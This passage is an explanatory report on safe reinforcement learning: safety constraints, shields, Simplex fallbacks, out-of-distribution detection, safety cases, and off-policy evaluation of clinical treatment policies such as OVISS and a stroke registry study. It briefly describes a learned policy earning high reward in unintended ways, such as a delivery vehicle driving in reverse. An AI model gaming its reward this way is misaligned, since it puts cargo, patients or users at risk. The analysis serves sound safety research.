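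Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on tasks in which a simulated robot navigates among hazards. Costs in the worst tenth of episodes were 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies exceeded the budget even on average, because the Lagrangian method doesn't guarantee that a neural network will stay within it. An algorithm called CPO stayed within the budget on one task, with an average cost of 19 against a budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and it hardly did the task.

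Penalising cost more heavily didn't help in navigation, because the robot stopped doing anything useful before its worst episodes came within budget. But in simulated running with a speed limit, several methods trained policies that ran well and kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget. Tetteh and Fleming suspect that this works only where a policy can often be safe and successful in the same episode. They can't rule out other differences between running and navigation as the explanation, so a developer in another field would have to test whether it works there.

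### How a shield works

A constraint affects what a policy learns, while a shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces those that are unsafe. To build a shield, engineers need a model of the hazard, a set of safe states, a way to check actions and a rule for choosing substitutes.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) uses a model of a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Every half second the car chooses whether to accelerate, coast or brake, and accelerating or braking changes its speed by 2 m/s each second. At speed *v* it needs *v*²/4 metres to stop, so a state is safe if the obstacle is at least that far away. An action is safe if it leads to another safe state. The table applies this check to a car travelling at 10 m/s.

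| Proposed action | Distance covered in half a second | Distance then needed to stop | Minimum distance to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 5.25 m | 30.25 m | 35.5 m |
| Coast | 5 m | 25 m | 30 m |
| Brake | 4.75 m | 20.25 m | 25 m |

If the obstacle is 32 m away and the policy proposes to accelerate, the shield replaces that action with a safe one. Coasting would be safe, but a cautious designer might have the shield always brake. When no simple formula gives the safe states, software finds them by elimination. It removes the harmful states, then repeatedly removes any state in which every action could lead to a removed state, until no more can be removed.

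If the model is right and the car starts in a safe state, the car can never hit the obstacle, whatever the policy proposes. This guarantee also holds during training, when a policy is most likely to propose an unsafe action. Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, add that a shield of this kind never interferes with a policy that is already safe.

A shield that allowed only risk-free insulin doses would block nearly every useful one. The usual alternative is to allow an action if the chance of staying safe afterwards is at least, say, 99% of the chance with the safest action. But the policy can take an action that gives up this 1% at every decision, so after 50 decisions its chance of having stayed safe may be as low as 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%.

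Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can keep the overall risk within a limit and also avoid interfering with every acceptable policy. In their example, chance sends the system to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the overall limit on disaster is 50%. An acceptable policy can therefore choose the disastrous action in one state but not in both. The shield sees only the state that came up, so it can't tell whether the policy would also choose disaster in the other. It has to block the disastrous action in at least one state, which interferes with an acceptable policy that chooses it only there.

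A shield can still enforce an overall limit if it tracks how much of that limit has been used. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) has a total risk allowance for the episode. At each step, it permits only choices whose worst-case risk fits within the remaining allowance.

### Wrong models and late readings

On ice, the car in the example might slow by only 1 m/s each second and need 50 m to stop. The shield would still let it coast towards an obstacle 30 m away, and it would crash.

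Hamel-De le Court and colleagues handle model errors by building the shield on an uncertainty set instead of a single estimate. They compared the two approaches in simulated media streaming, a grid world and a version of Pac-Man. With small or moderate amounts of data, shields built on single estimates often broke the safety limit, although the shielded policies earned high rewards. Shields built on uncertainty sets stayed within the limit but interfered more. With very little data, the sets were so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

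This guarantee holds with 95% confidence, but like other robustness guarantees, if it was established on dry roads, it doesn't apply on ice. No number of samples can prove that an outcome is impossible, so the designers must know in advance which outcomes can occur, or assume a minimum probability for each possible outcome.

Late readings cause a different error. If the car's distance sensor is half a second behind and shows 28 m, the obstacle is really 23 m away and the car can no longer stop in time. Cano Córdoba's shields allow for this by working out every state the system could be in by now and permitting only actions that are safe in all of them. This makes the shields more cautious. In a grid world where a robot collects treasure while avoiding a child, a delay of three steps cut the robot's score from 50 to 30.

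Cano Córdoba then tested the shields in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, after making its standard driver more reckless. In one test another car approached the same junction, and in the other pedestrians were near a crossing. The shields prevented every collision at delays of up to 1.5 seconds. They braked earlier as the delay grew, often for dangers that never arose. Computing the junction shield took 1.5 seconds without a delay and 167 seconds with the longest delay.

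In the pedestrian test, the car occasionally reached a state where the shield had no safe action available, because the model rounds positions and speeds. This caused no harm, but the guarantee doesn't cover such states. An engineer has to decide beforehand what the car should do in them, and braking hard is the obvious choice at low speed.

A second experiment, in simulated valet parking, used shields that tolerate a small risk. Each nearby pedestrian had a separate shield, and the car could take only actions that all the shields allowed. In principle, one shield could require the car to brake while another required it to accelerate, but this never happened in the tests. Over 20 scenes of 20 seconds each, an ordinary emergency brake was active 19% of the time on its own and 8% of the time with the shields added. The ride was gentlest with the shields alone. The car braked most with both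 systems, probably because the cautious effects of the two added up.

The valet experiment is better evidence about comfort than about safety. The car kept about 4 m from the nearest pedestrian under all three arrangements. Even 20 scenes without a collision would be consistent with an underlying collision rate of one in seven scenes.

### Handing over control

A shield corrects one action at a time, but sometimes it is better to switch from the policy to another controller. The *Simplex architecture* makes this possible. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller, a simpler and more dependable controller, and a module that switches between them. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to work by Sha in 2001 and describes its later spread to flight control and spacecraft.

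The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still recover. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule anew for each use. They also need a safe fallback, which is easier to find for a car than for a patient. A car can usually pull over, but a patient who suddenly gets no insulin may be in danger, so a ward would need to return to its normal dosing protocol. A trading program can stop sending orders, but that doesn't sell what it has already bought.

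A second copy of the same neural network is a poor fallback. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault that every identical copy shares. The standard defence is a backup with a different design.

Simplex is especially attractive now that training is inexpensive. If the safety argument depends only on the switch and the fallback, a developer can retrain the policy every week without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a common way of certifying such systems does not allow this. Suppose testers find that the switch misses one danger in 10,000 with the present policy. A new policy may drive faster or follow other cars more closely, and so meet dangers that the switch misses more often. The measured rate would then be a poor estimate for the new policy.

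### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A switch can also respond to conditions that differ from those in training. Recognising such conditions is called *out-of-distribution detection*. *DEEDEE* (2025) gives the example of a car trained mostly in cities that recognises a rural road or extreme weather, then parks or hands control to a person.

In reinforcement learning, an environment may look familiar but respond to actions in unfamiliar ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that the detector has to consider the system's interaction with its environment. For example, a patient starting a new drug may have ordinary glucose readings but respond unusually to insulin. A detector could detect this by predicting each reading from the previous one and the insulin dose, and raising an alarm when the actual reading is very unlikely. *Action-Conditioned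 Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether comparing this forward prediction with a backward one improves detection. It found no advantage, and the forward prediction alone worked better by some measures.

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. If one moment in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of those and 1% of normal moments, about 91% of its alarms will be false. The same study warns that false alarms cause needless shutdowns and lead operators to ignore alerts, while missed anomalies let dangerous operation continue. Publishing the test conditions lets developers tune later detectors to them, so the study recommends testing on kinds of anomaly that the developers haven't seen.

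### From separate checks to a safety case

A developer may have a constraint, a shield, a fallback and a detector, and still not know whether together they make the system safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) present AMLAS-RL, a method for building safety cases that they adapted from AMLAS, an existing method for programs that learn from labelled examples.

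| Stage | Evidence | What is specific to reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A description of the system and its surroundings, with safety requirements for the learned part | Nothing |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can build and test | They concern sequences of actions, since one action is rarely unsafe by itself |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, and plans for training, internal testing and verification | A simulator and a plan for exploration replace a fixed dataset |
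| 4. Learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The log includes the reward and any cost function |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | Tests look for harmful ways of earning a high reward |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system, and a log of its errors | The log covers the sequence of states before each error |

Stage 3 changes the most. The developers have to justify the simulator by showing that it reproduces real motion, covers the conditions of use and supplies readings like those of the real sensors. They also have to plan exploration, because a policy learns little about situations it rarely enters. The independent team writes its verification plan at this stage and keeps it from the developers.

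Imrie and colleagues expect the training reward to show whether the program is learning, but little about how it behaves. For example, a delivery vehicle might earn a high reward by always driving in reverse, which could endanger its cargo.

The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a destination among eight unsafe zones and an obstacle. It has to succeed in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The developers ran 1,000 trials. The independent team ran 500 similar trials, then 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

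| Test | Missions completed | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Independent team, random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Independent team, starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' trials but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should go back to stage 3 and revise the plans.

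The example supports testing dangerous situations separately, although the figures are less precise than they look. With 250 trials, a true success rate of 60% could easily produce 57.6% by chance. The developers' own figure of 60.2%, from 1,000 trials, is also uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

The requirement on unsafe zones has a more serious problem. A single mission puts the cargo at substantial risk when it reaches 20 steps in these zones, but the tests compare that limit with an average over all missions. An average of 15.9 allows many missions to go well past 20. This is a realistic worry because the vehicle drives in Safety-Gymnasium, the same set of simulated tasks in which Tetteh and Fleming found such severe safety violations in the worst episodes.

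### Written to persuade

The developer usually writes the safety case and wants approval. It can choose the requirements, the simulator and the tests, so it can produce a misleading case without stating anything false. The delivery vehicle's developers could have stopped after their own trials and truthfully reported that the vehicle met every requirement.

An independent team helps because it chooses different tests and gains nothing from a pass. It can also question the argument itself and could catch errors like these in the delivery example. The published reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would give the vehicle ten points for a crash, and the formal verification conditions swap the codes for a collision and a successful arrival. Judging by the results, these errors appear only in the paper, but in a real system they could be disastrous.

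Independent testing has limits. In the example, both teams used the same simulator and accepted the same requirements, so neither would have found an error in either. A hidden test also stops being hidden once the developers learn why they failed it. A challenger needs new tests for each attempt because a system can withstand familiar attacks and still lose to a new one, as Tseng and colleagues' Go program did.

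When policies are easy to train, a developer can keep submitting new ones until one passes. Suppose the requirement is a 60% success rate, the true rate is 58%, and the challenger runs 500 trials. One such policy has about a one in five chance of passing by luck. With ten, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 90%. Raising the pass mark to 64% would cut the chance for ten policies to about 4%, but it would also reject about four in five policies whose true success rate is 62%.

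## Judging a treatment policy from past patient records

Testers can send a simulated delivery vehicle on 500 extra missions, but they can't give 500 patients untested drug doses. Instead, they usually use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates from hospital records how past patients would have fared under the new policy. Most of the healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed relied on this evidence alone.

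Most treatment policies also learn from records, since trial and error on patients is rarely acceptable. Evaluation can catch mistakes in learning before they do much harm, but it uses the same kind of records. Someone who builds a program to predict deaths can hold back a fifth of the records and compare its predictions with the real outcomes. This doesn't solve the problem for a treatment policy, because the held-back records also lack the outcomes of treatments the patients didn't receive.

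### Giving more weight to some patients

*Importance sampling* gives extra weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble what the new policy would have chosen. Write μ(*a*|*s*) for the probability that clinicians choose action *a* in state *s*, and π(*a*|*s*) for the probability that the new policy does. The weight of patient *i*, who went through *T* decisions, is

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

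If *G*ᵢ is the patient's discounted sum of rewards and there are *N* patients, the ordinary and weighted estimates of the policy's value are

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i G_i \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose the policy always recommends one particular treatment and clinicians choose that treatment half the time. Each match multiplies a patient's weight by 1/0.5 = 2, and a single mismatch makes it zero. Over ten decisions, about one patient in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 receives the recommended treatment every time. A hospital with 10,000 patients would therefore have about ten with nonzero weight, each with a weight of 1,024. If two of those ten died, the estimated death rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%.

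The weighted form helps when the number of matches varies by chance. Suppose 15 patients match instead of 10, 12 of them survive, and the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. Ordinary importance sampling gives a survival rate of 12 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 123%. The weighted form gives 12 / 15, or 80%. It is slightly biased in small samples, but most researchers accept the bias to get steadier estimates.

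The *effective sample size* shows how many equally weighted patients would give about as much information:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If their weights are 97, 1, 1 and 1, it is 1.06, because one patient has nearly all the weight. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, calculated the effective sample size for a policy that chooses drugs for stroke patients. It was about 94 from the records of 44,894 people, or 0.21%, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. Some weights were enormous because clinicians rarely used some of the treatments, and calculating a weight involves dividing by the probability that clinicians would choose the treatment. A long series of decisions can also produce extreme weights, but these patients had only two decisions each.

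A treatment policy is easier to evaluate from past patient records when it mostly agrees with the doctors' decisions, so the policies that would change practice the most have the least evidence behind them.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) doesn't need patients who followed the policy from start to finish. It trains a model *Q* to predict the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the new policy afterwards. For each recorded step, with reward *r* and next state *s′*, the model's next version learns to match

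$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s',a')$$

For a recorded insulin dose, the target combines the reward that followed with the model's value for the dose the new policy would choose the next morning, regardless of what the doctor gave. After many rounds, the policy's value is the average of *Q* over the patients' starting states and the policy's first actions.

As with a world model, the predictions for treatments that doctors seldom gave are close to guesses.

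Some studies skip this step and report the values that the learning algorithm calculated while choosing its policy. These direct values tend to be too high. Over about 450 training runs, Rhee found that they exceeded the FQE estimates by 5 to 131 times. FQE can also be wrong, so that range measures disagreement between the two methods. However, Rhee cites earlier work in which FQE ranked policies more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for direct values.

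### Sicker patients get stronger treatment

Both methods assume that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. *Confounding by severity* occurs when doctors give a treatment mainly to sicker patients, who would have done worse anyway. In this invented example, the treatment prevents one death in ten among severe cases and one in five among mild ones.

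| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 4 (4%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Severe cases | 900 | 324 (36%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 328 (33%) | 1,000 | 85 (8.5%) |

Someone who sees only the bottom row would conclude that the treatment kills people. Comparing mild cases with mild cases and severe cases with severe cases corrects this mistake if the records include severity, but real records capture it only partly.

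### The AI Clinician

The best-known treatment policy learned from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Every four hours, it chose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reward was 100 points if the patient survived and −100 if not. Its developers used weighted importance sampling to estimate from old records that its choices were better on average than those of human clinicians. That result drew many researchers to the field.

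Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, rebuilt the sepsis task with data from the same source and corrected some problems. The original task had treated records with gaps as consecutive, and its description of the patient had included the fluid given over four hours, which is part of the action. They then ran 17,550 evaluations, one for every combination of ten policies, nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds.

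The ten policies included some that no doctor would use, such as choosing doses at random or always giving the maximum. With a reward based on a standard early-warning score, the doctors' recorded treatment earned −4.39. Weighted importance sampling estimated −3.84 for random treatment, which is better. A *doubly robust* method, which combines importance weights with a model of the rewards, rated all ten policies above the doctors' treatment.

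Random dosing is almost certainly not better than intensive-care medicine, so the evaluation must be wrong. Luo and colleagues traced part of the error to μ, the probability of each clinical choice, which researchers have to estimate. The smallest probabilities produce the largest weights, and the model's estimates of these were often the worst. A standard correction for over- or underconfident probabilities made the extreme weights even larger. The best algorithm also changed with the reward. Their tests cover one disease and one database, but they show that a favourable score from weighted importance sampling can be very weak evidence that a policy is good.

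### OVISS

The most prominent recent study is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), which Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. In septic shock, sepsis causes a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a vasopressor, and may then add a second one, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established the best time to add it. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a policy to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin.

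They derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

| In the external records | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule for starting vasopressin scored better than clinicians' actual decisions under weighted importance sampling. In a separate analysis, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours in which treatment matched the rule with hours in which it didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The odds of dying in hospital were lower when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). All of this evidence is observational, because no doctor was using the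 rule. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 14% started it in the recommended hour.

Kalimouttou and colleagues made several checks for confounding. One was the *E-value*, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

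$$E = \text{RR} + \sqrt{\text{RR}\,(\text{RR} - 1)}$$

When deaths are common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90. Inverting that gives 1.11, and the formula gives 1.11 + 0.35 = 1.46, the reported value. A factor could therefore account for the whole apparent benefit if, for example, it made a match with the rule about 1.46 times as likely and reduced the risk of death by the same factor. In intensive care, prompt antibiotics could plausibly have such an effect.

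They also added information about the hospital and ward to the Pittsburgh data, which moved the odds ratio to 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). The direction of the effect is the same, but the interval now includes 1, so there may be no effect.

Two further tests checked for effects that shouldn't exist. In the first, matching the rule had no clear link with whether patients died in an odd- or even-numbered hour. This is weak reassurance, because severe illness makes death more likely in odd and even hours alike, so the same result could occur despite heavy confounding by severity. In the second, a crude rule of always starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock had no clear link with mortality. This test is more informative, because confounding could have made that rule look good or bad.

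The result was sensitive to changes in the set-up. The odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) with a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99. The result was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward.

### What the critics of OVISS say

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, praise the study's reporting and its external data, but list important factors it left out, including the choice of antibiotics, bacterial culture results and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. They also think its comparison with simple rules was too easy. One rule took effect only when the norepinephrine dose passed 0.7 µg/kg/min, and they suggest 0.25 as a fairer threshold.

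They consider the mortality benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest. A pooled analysis of randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The 0.90 implied by OVISS is inside that interval, so the trials don't contradict it, but they don't confirm it either because they didn't test this rule.

The reward is easier to criticise because it can give the same score to a patient who survives and one who dies, outcomes few doctors or families would call equal. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care doctors, lists the points as −20 for death, +1 for each hour survived and small bonuses for improving measurements. Ignoring the bonuses, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours earns 24 points. A patient who dies there after 44 hours also earns 44 − 20 = 24.

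The Bottom Line's reviewer, Hrishee Vaidya, also objects that the learning method could choose, without penalty, actions that no clinician had taken in a similar state. He co-authored Frost and colleagues' study, so the review and the study aren't fully independent critiques. He would still like to see such a system evaluated clinically, with a person checking its decisions.

Other doctors were cautious about the study. Lesnick, reviewing it for JournalFeed, called it "interesting but not practice-changing". In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care specialist Natalie Achamallah says the study doesn't establish that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

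### The stroke registry study

Rhee's August 2026 study is useful because it shows how a treatment policy's apparent success disappeared. Rhee, who works for a medical AI company in Seoul, used the records of 44,894 patients treated at 20 large South Korean hospitals from 2018 onwards. The policy chose among six combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once in the acute phase and again at discharge.

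The reward depended on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the *modified Rankin Scale*, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided the score by six and made it negative, so each point on the scale lowered the reward by about 0.167. The standard version also had a penalty for death and a bonus for an excellent recovery. A second version added a penalty if the patient's condition clearly worsened within 72 hours.

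None of five families of algorithms beat the physicians in an initial comparison. Rhee then used FQE to compare the policy from one of them, conservative Q-learning (CQL), with the physicians' decisions under different rewards. With the early-worsening penalty, the CQL policy appeared better by 0.0101, with *p* = 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37, which many readers would take as strong evidence.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. To test this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's three-month score from 743 facts known at the start, excluding treatment. The predictions explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The adjusted reward depends only on the difference between the actual and predicted scores. It is +0.167 for a patient predicted to score 4 who ends at 3, and −0.167 for one predicted to score 1 who ends at 2.

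| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | 95% confidence interval | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 4.70 |
| With early-worsening penalty | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 18.37 |
| Same, final outcome adjusted | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 | not given |
| Same, outcome and penalty adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 2.65 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 | 11.44 |
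| One-year outcome, adjusted | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 | none |

With both parts of the reward adjusted, the gain was 0.0025 (*p* = 0.291), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Adjusting only the final outcome lowered the estimate by 0.0167. Adjusting the penalty as well reversed part of that drop, leaving a net fall of 0.0076. The one-year results, from 35,744 of the patients, follow the same pattern.

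Other methods also gave little support to the policy. Rhee estimated the benefit of statins without reinforcement learning, by fitting separate outcome models to patients who received them and patients who didn't. The same adjustment removed 75% of the apparent benefit, and 90% among the 9,900 patients whose treatment was most in doubt. Rhee also found no significant reduction in second strokes, which these drugs are meant to prevent, for any of the treatments compared.

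The adjustment may have removed some real benefit. Rhee estimates that it could remove up to 27% of a true treatment effect. When only the final outcome is adjusted, allowing for a loss of that size raises the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still under 3% of one point on the scale. Even the original gain of 0.0101 was only 6% of a point.

### Why the E-value missed the problem

An E-value concerns unrecorded factors. In the stroke study, severity was recorded and entered the calculation through the reward, which Rhee calls *reward-embedded confounding*. A large E-value does not rule this out, because the formula assumes the analysis has correctly handled everything in the data.

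The E-value of 18.37 was also less impressive than it looked. Rhee had to convert a difference in policy value into a risk ratio, and acknowledges that the method is non-standard, as no standard one exists. It divides the gain by its statistical uncertainty, so a tiny gain measured precisely gets a huge E-value. Here it turned a gain of 0.06 points into a risk ratio of about 9.4. The same gain gets an E-value of 36 or 302 under other assumptions about how many of the 15 training runs count as independent.

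In an exact calculation, subtracting a number that depends only on the patient's condition at the start would lower the value of every policy by the same amount, leaving the gap between the policy and the physicians unchanged. The gap changed, so the estimation was inexact. Severity accounts for most of the variation in outcomes, and a small error in modelling it can easily exceed a treatment effect of 0.01. The prediction model also used 743 facts about each patient, while the policy used 421, and the adjusted reward dropped the separate terms for death and excellent recovery. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the gain was fragile than of how much of it came from severity.

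The study covers one registry, in hospitals that already followed the guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. About 98% of the facts describing a patient were the same at both decisions, so the task was close to a single choice. The study also concerns a different treatment from OVISS, so it doesn't show that the vasopressin result is wrong, but it is a good reason to run the same test on OVISS, whose reward also depends on death and on measurements that reflect how ill a patient is.

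### When the clock is wrong

Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most algorithms are designed for regular time steps. Researchers often group the data into equal time intervals, or bins, and average the values in each. Frost and colleagues found that 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed resampled data to regular intervals.

Suppose a nurse reads a glucose of 250 mg/dL at 1 pm and raises the insulin at 1.10 pm. Both events fall in the bin from noon to 4 pm. Researchers are advised to pair each action with readings from the previous bin, to avoid using readings taken after the action. The extra insulin then appears to be a response to the morning's normal glucose and the cause of the 250 reading. In intensive-care records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal of cause and effect in over 70% of the cases where a reading and the insulin change that followed it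 shared a bin.

One study measured the harm from grouping records into four-hour bins, using 30 virtual diabetes patients whose true outcomes a simulator could supply. Policies trained on the binned data did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) on the binned data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as the policies achieved, but it was reasonably accurate on the original timings. The simulated clinician acted at random intervals, whereas real doctors act faster when a patient deteriorates, so the size of the error may differ on a real ward.

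*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compares time steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Policies with one- or two-hour steps performed best overall, though the pattern varied with the set-up. A drawback of shorter steps is that each importance weight has more factors. If clinicians agree with a policy in 95% of hours, and each hour is independent, only about one patient in 470 matches it for all 120 hours. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals and using a version of the MDP that allows steps of different lengths.

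Merging records can also destroy information that no amount of data will restore. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove exactly when this happens in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Two patient histories can be merged without this loss only if every action that matters has the same weight, π/μ, in both.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have rising glucose and half have falling glucose, but the dataset records only an average of 180 for each patient. Clinicians treat a random half of each group, and a new policy would treat only the rising group. In the records, half of the treated patients recover, as do half of the untreated ones. If the rising group recovers only with treatment and the falling group only without it, every patient would recover under the new policy, but if the reverse is true, none would. Both possibilities produce the same records, so data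 from more patients would not help distinguish them.

### Why caution and robustness don't repair confounding

Cautious or robust algorithms can still have these problems. The spurious gain in the stroke study came from CQL, a cautious algorithm that lowers the estimated value of actions that are unusual in the data, which discourages a policy from choosing treatments nobody has tried. This penalty does not remove confounding, because confounding distorts the estimates for common treatments as well.

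In the invented table of mild and severe cases, half of the patients received the treatment, so neither choice is unusual. If the records omit severity, a cautious algorithm withholds the treatment, because 33% of treated patients died, compared with 8.5% of untreated patients. But 20% of all these patients would die if everyone received the treatment, and 22.5% would die if nobody did.

A robust algorithm with a total-variation uncertainty set makes the same mistake. If up to 0.14 of probability can shift towards death, the worst-case death rates are about 47% with treatment and 22.5% without. The set now includes the true death rates, and the guarantee holds because no more than 22.5% of patients die. But the algorithm still withholds a treatment that would have saved 2.5 patients per hundred. Enlarging the set raises both worst-case rates equally, so the choice doesn't change until both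 reach 100%.

### Auditing a claim based on records

The first two and last four checks below make up the six-step checklist that Rhee proposes. The middle three follow from the work of Luo, Frost, Lee and their colleagues.

| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| An FQE estimate | The algorithm's own values are at least twice as large |
| Effective sample size, if the claim uses importance sampling | Below 10% of the patients |
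| Scores of absurd policies, such as random doses | Any of them beats the clinicians |
| Timing | Causes and effects share a bin, or the gain vanishes with another step length |
| Information lost from the records | The policy or the doctors used distinctions that the dataset merges |
| Unrecorded factors | A low E-value, or an obvious omission such as antibiotics |
| Severity in the reward | The gain shrinks after subtracting the predicted outcome |
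| A method without reinforcement learning, and a direct clinical outcome | Either one shows no benefit |
| Subgroups and hospitals | The gain comes from a few of them, or changes direction |

Nobody has yet tested the six-step checklist on other datasets, and its thresholds are rules of thumb. Rhee applied it to three well-known studies, including the AI Clinician, and found that none reported fitted Q evaluation (FQE) or adjusted its reward for severity. A claim that passes every check justifies testing the policy prospectively, but not yet using it to direct treatment.

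The developer should also write down the reward, the time step and the checks before seeing any results. Trying many rewards raises the chance of a lucky result, just as submitting many policies to a safety test does. Rhee tried 14 rewards. If a policy had no real advantage and the 14 tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach *p* < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

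## Patient trials and device approval

A treatment policy can pass every check on old records and still fail on a ward. The hospital's computers may send it data too late, doctors may ignore its advice, or patients may do no better with it than without it.

Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, arranges the evidence a policy needs into six rungs, from defining the problem to monitoring a system in routine use. The ladder comes from a review of selected papers, and no regulator requires developers to follow it. It is most useful for working out which rung a particular system has reached.

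### Six rungs of evidence

| Rung | What it tests | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formulation | Whether the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense | Whether any policy would help |
| 2. Identification | Whether the records allow a fair comparison of treatments | How good a particular policy is |
| 3. Estimation | How well the policy would have done, by off-policy evaluation | The effect of anything the records leave out |
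| 4. Stress testing | Whether the estimate survives other rewards, patient groups and conditions | Failures that nobody thought to test |
| 5. Prospective study | Whether the system works in daily practice and, with a control group, whether it helps | Whether the benefit lasts or extends to other hospitals |
| 6. Lifecycle monitoring | Whether the system still works as patients, staff and treatments change | What caused a change in outcomes, if there is no comparison group |

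Checks for confounding, effective sample size and sensitivity to the reward come before the prospective study, so they put no patient at risk. A good result at a later stage doesn't make up for a gap in an earlier one. For example, hospital records may show a drug that a doctor ordered but no nurse gave. If a policy is trained on those records, its estimate of the drug's effect will be based partly on patients who never received it, and a later trial in a hospital with better records might not reveal the mistake.

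Zhao also warns against expressing absolute clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards, because a program can trade a penalty against a gain elsewhere.

A prospective study can start with silent deployment, move on to limited use by doctors and end with a controlled trial. In silent deployment, the policy makes recommendations for current patients but no one follows them, so the study can't measure their effects. Once doctors follow the recommendations, patients may enter states that were rare in the old records. For instance, a policy that gives more insulin in the morning will lead to more patients with low glucose in the afternoon, and it may have learned little about treating them.

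Zhao wants every study to name the highest rung it has reached, so that nobody mistakes a simulation for a clinical result.

### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

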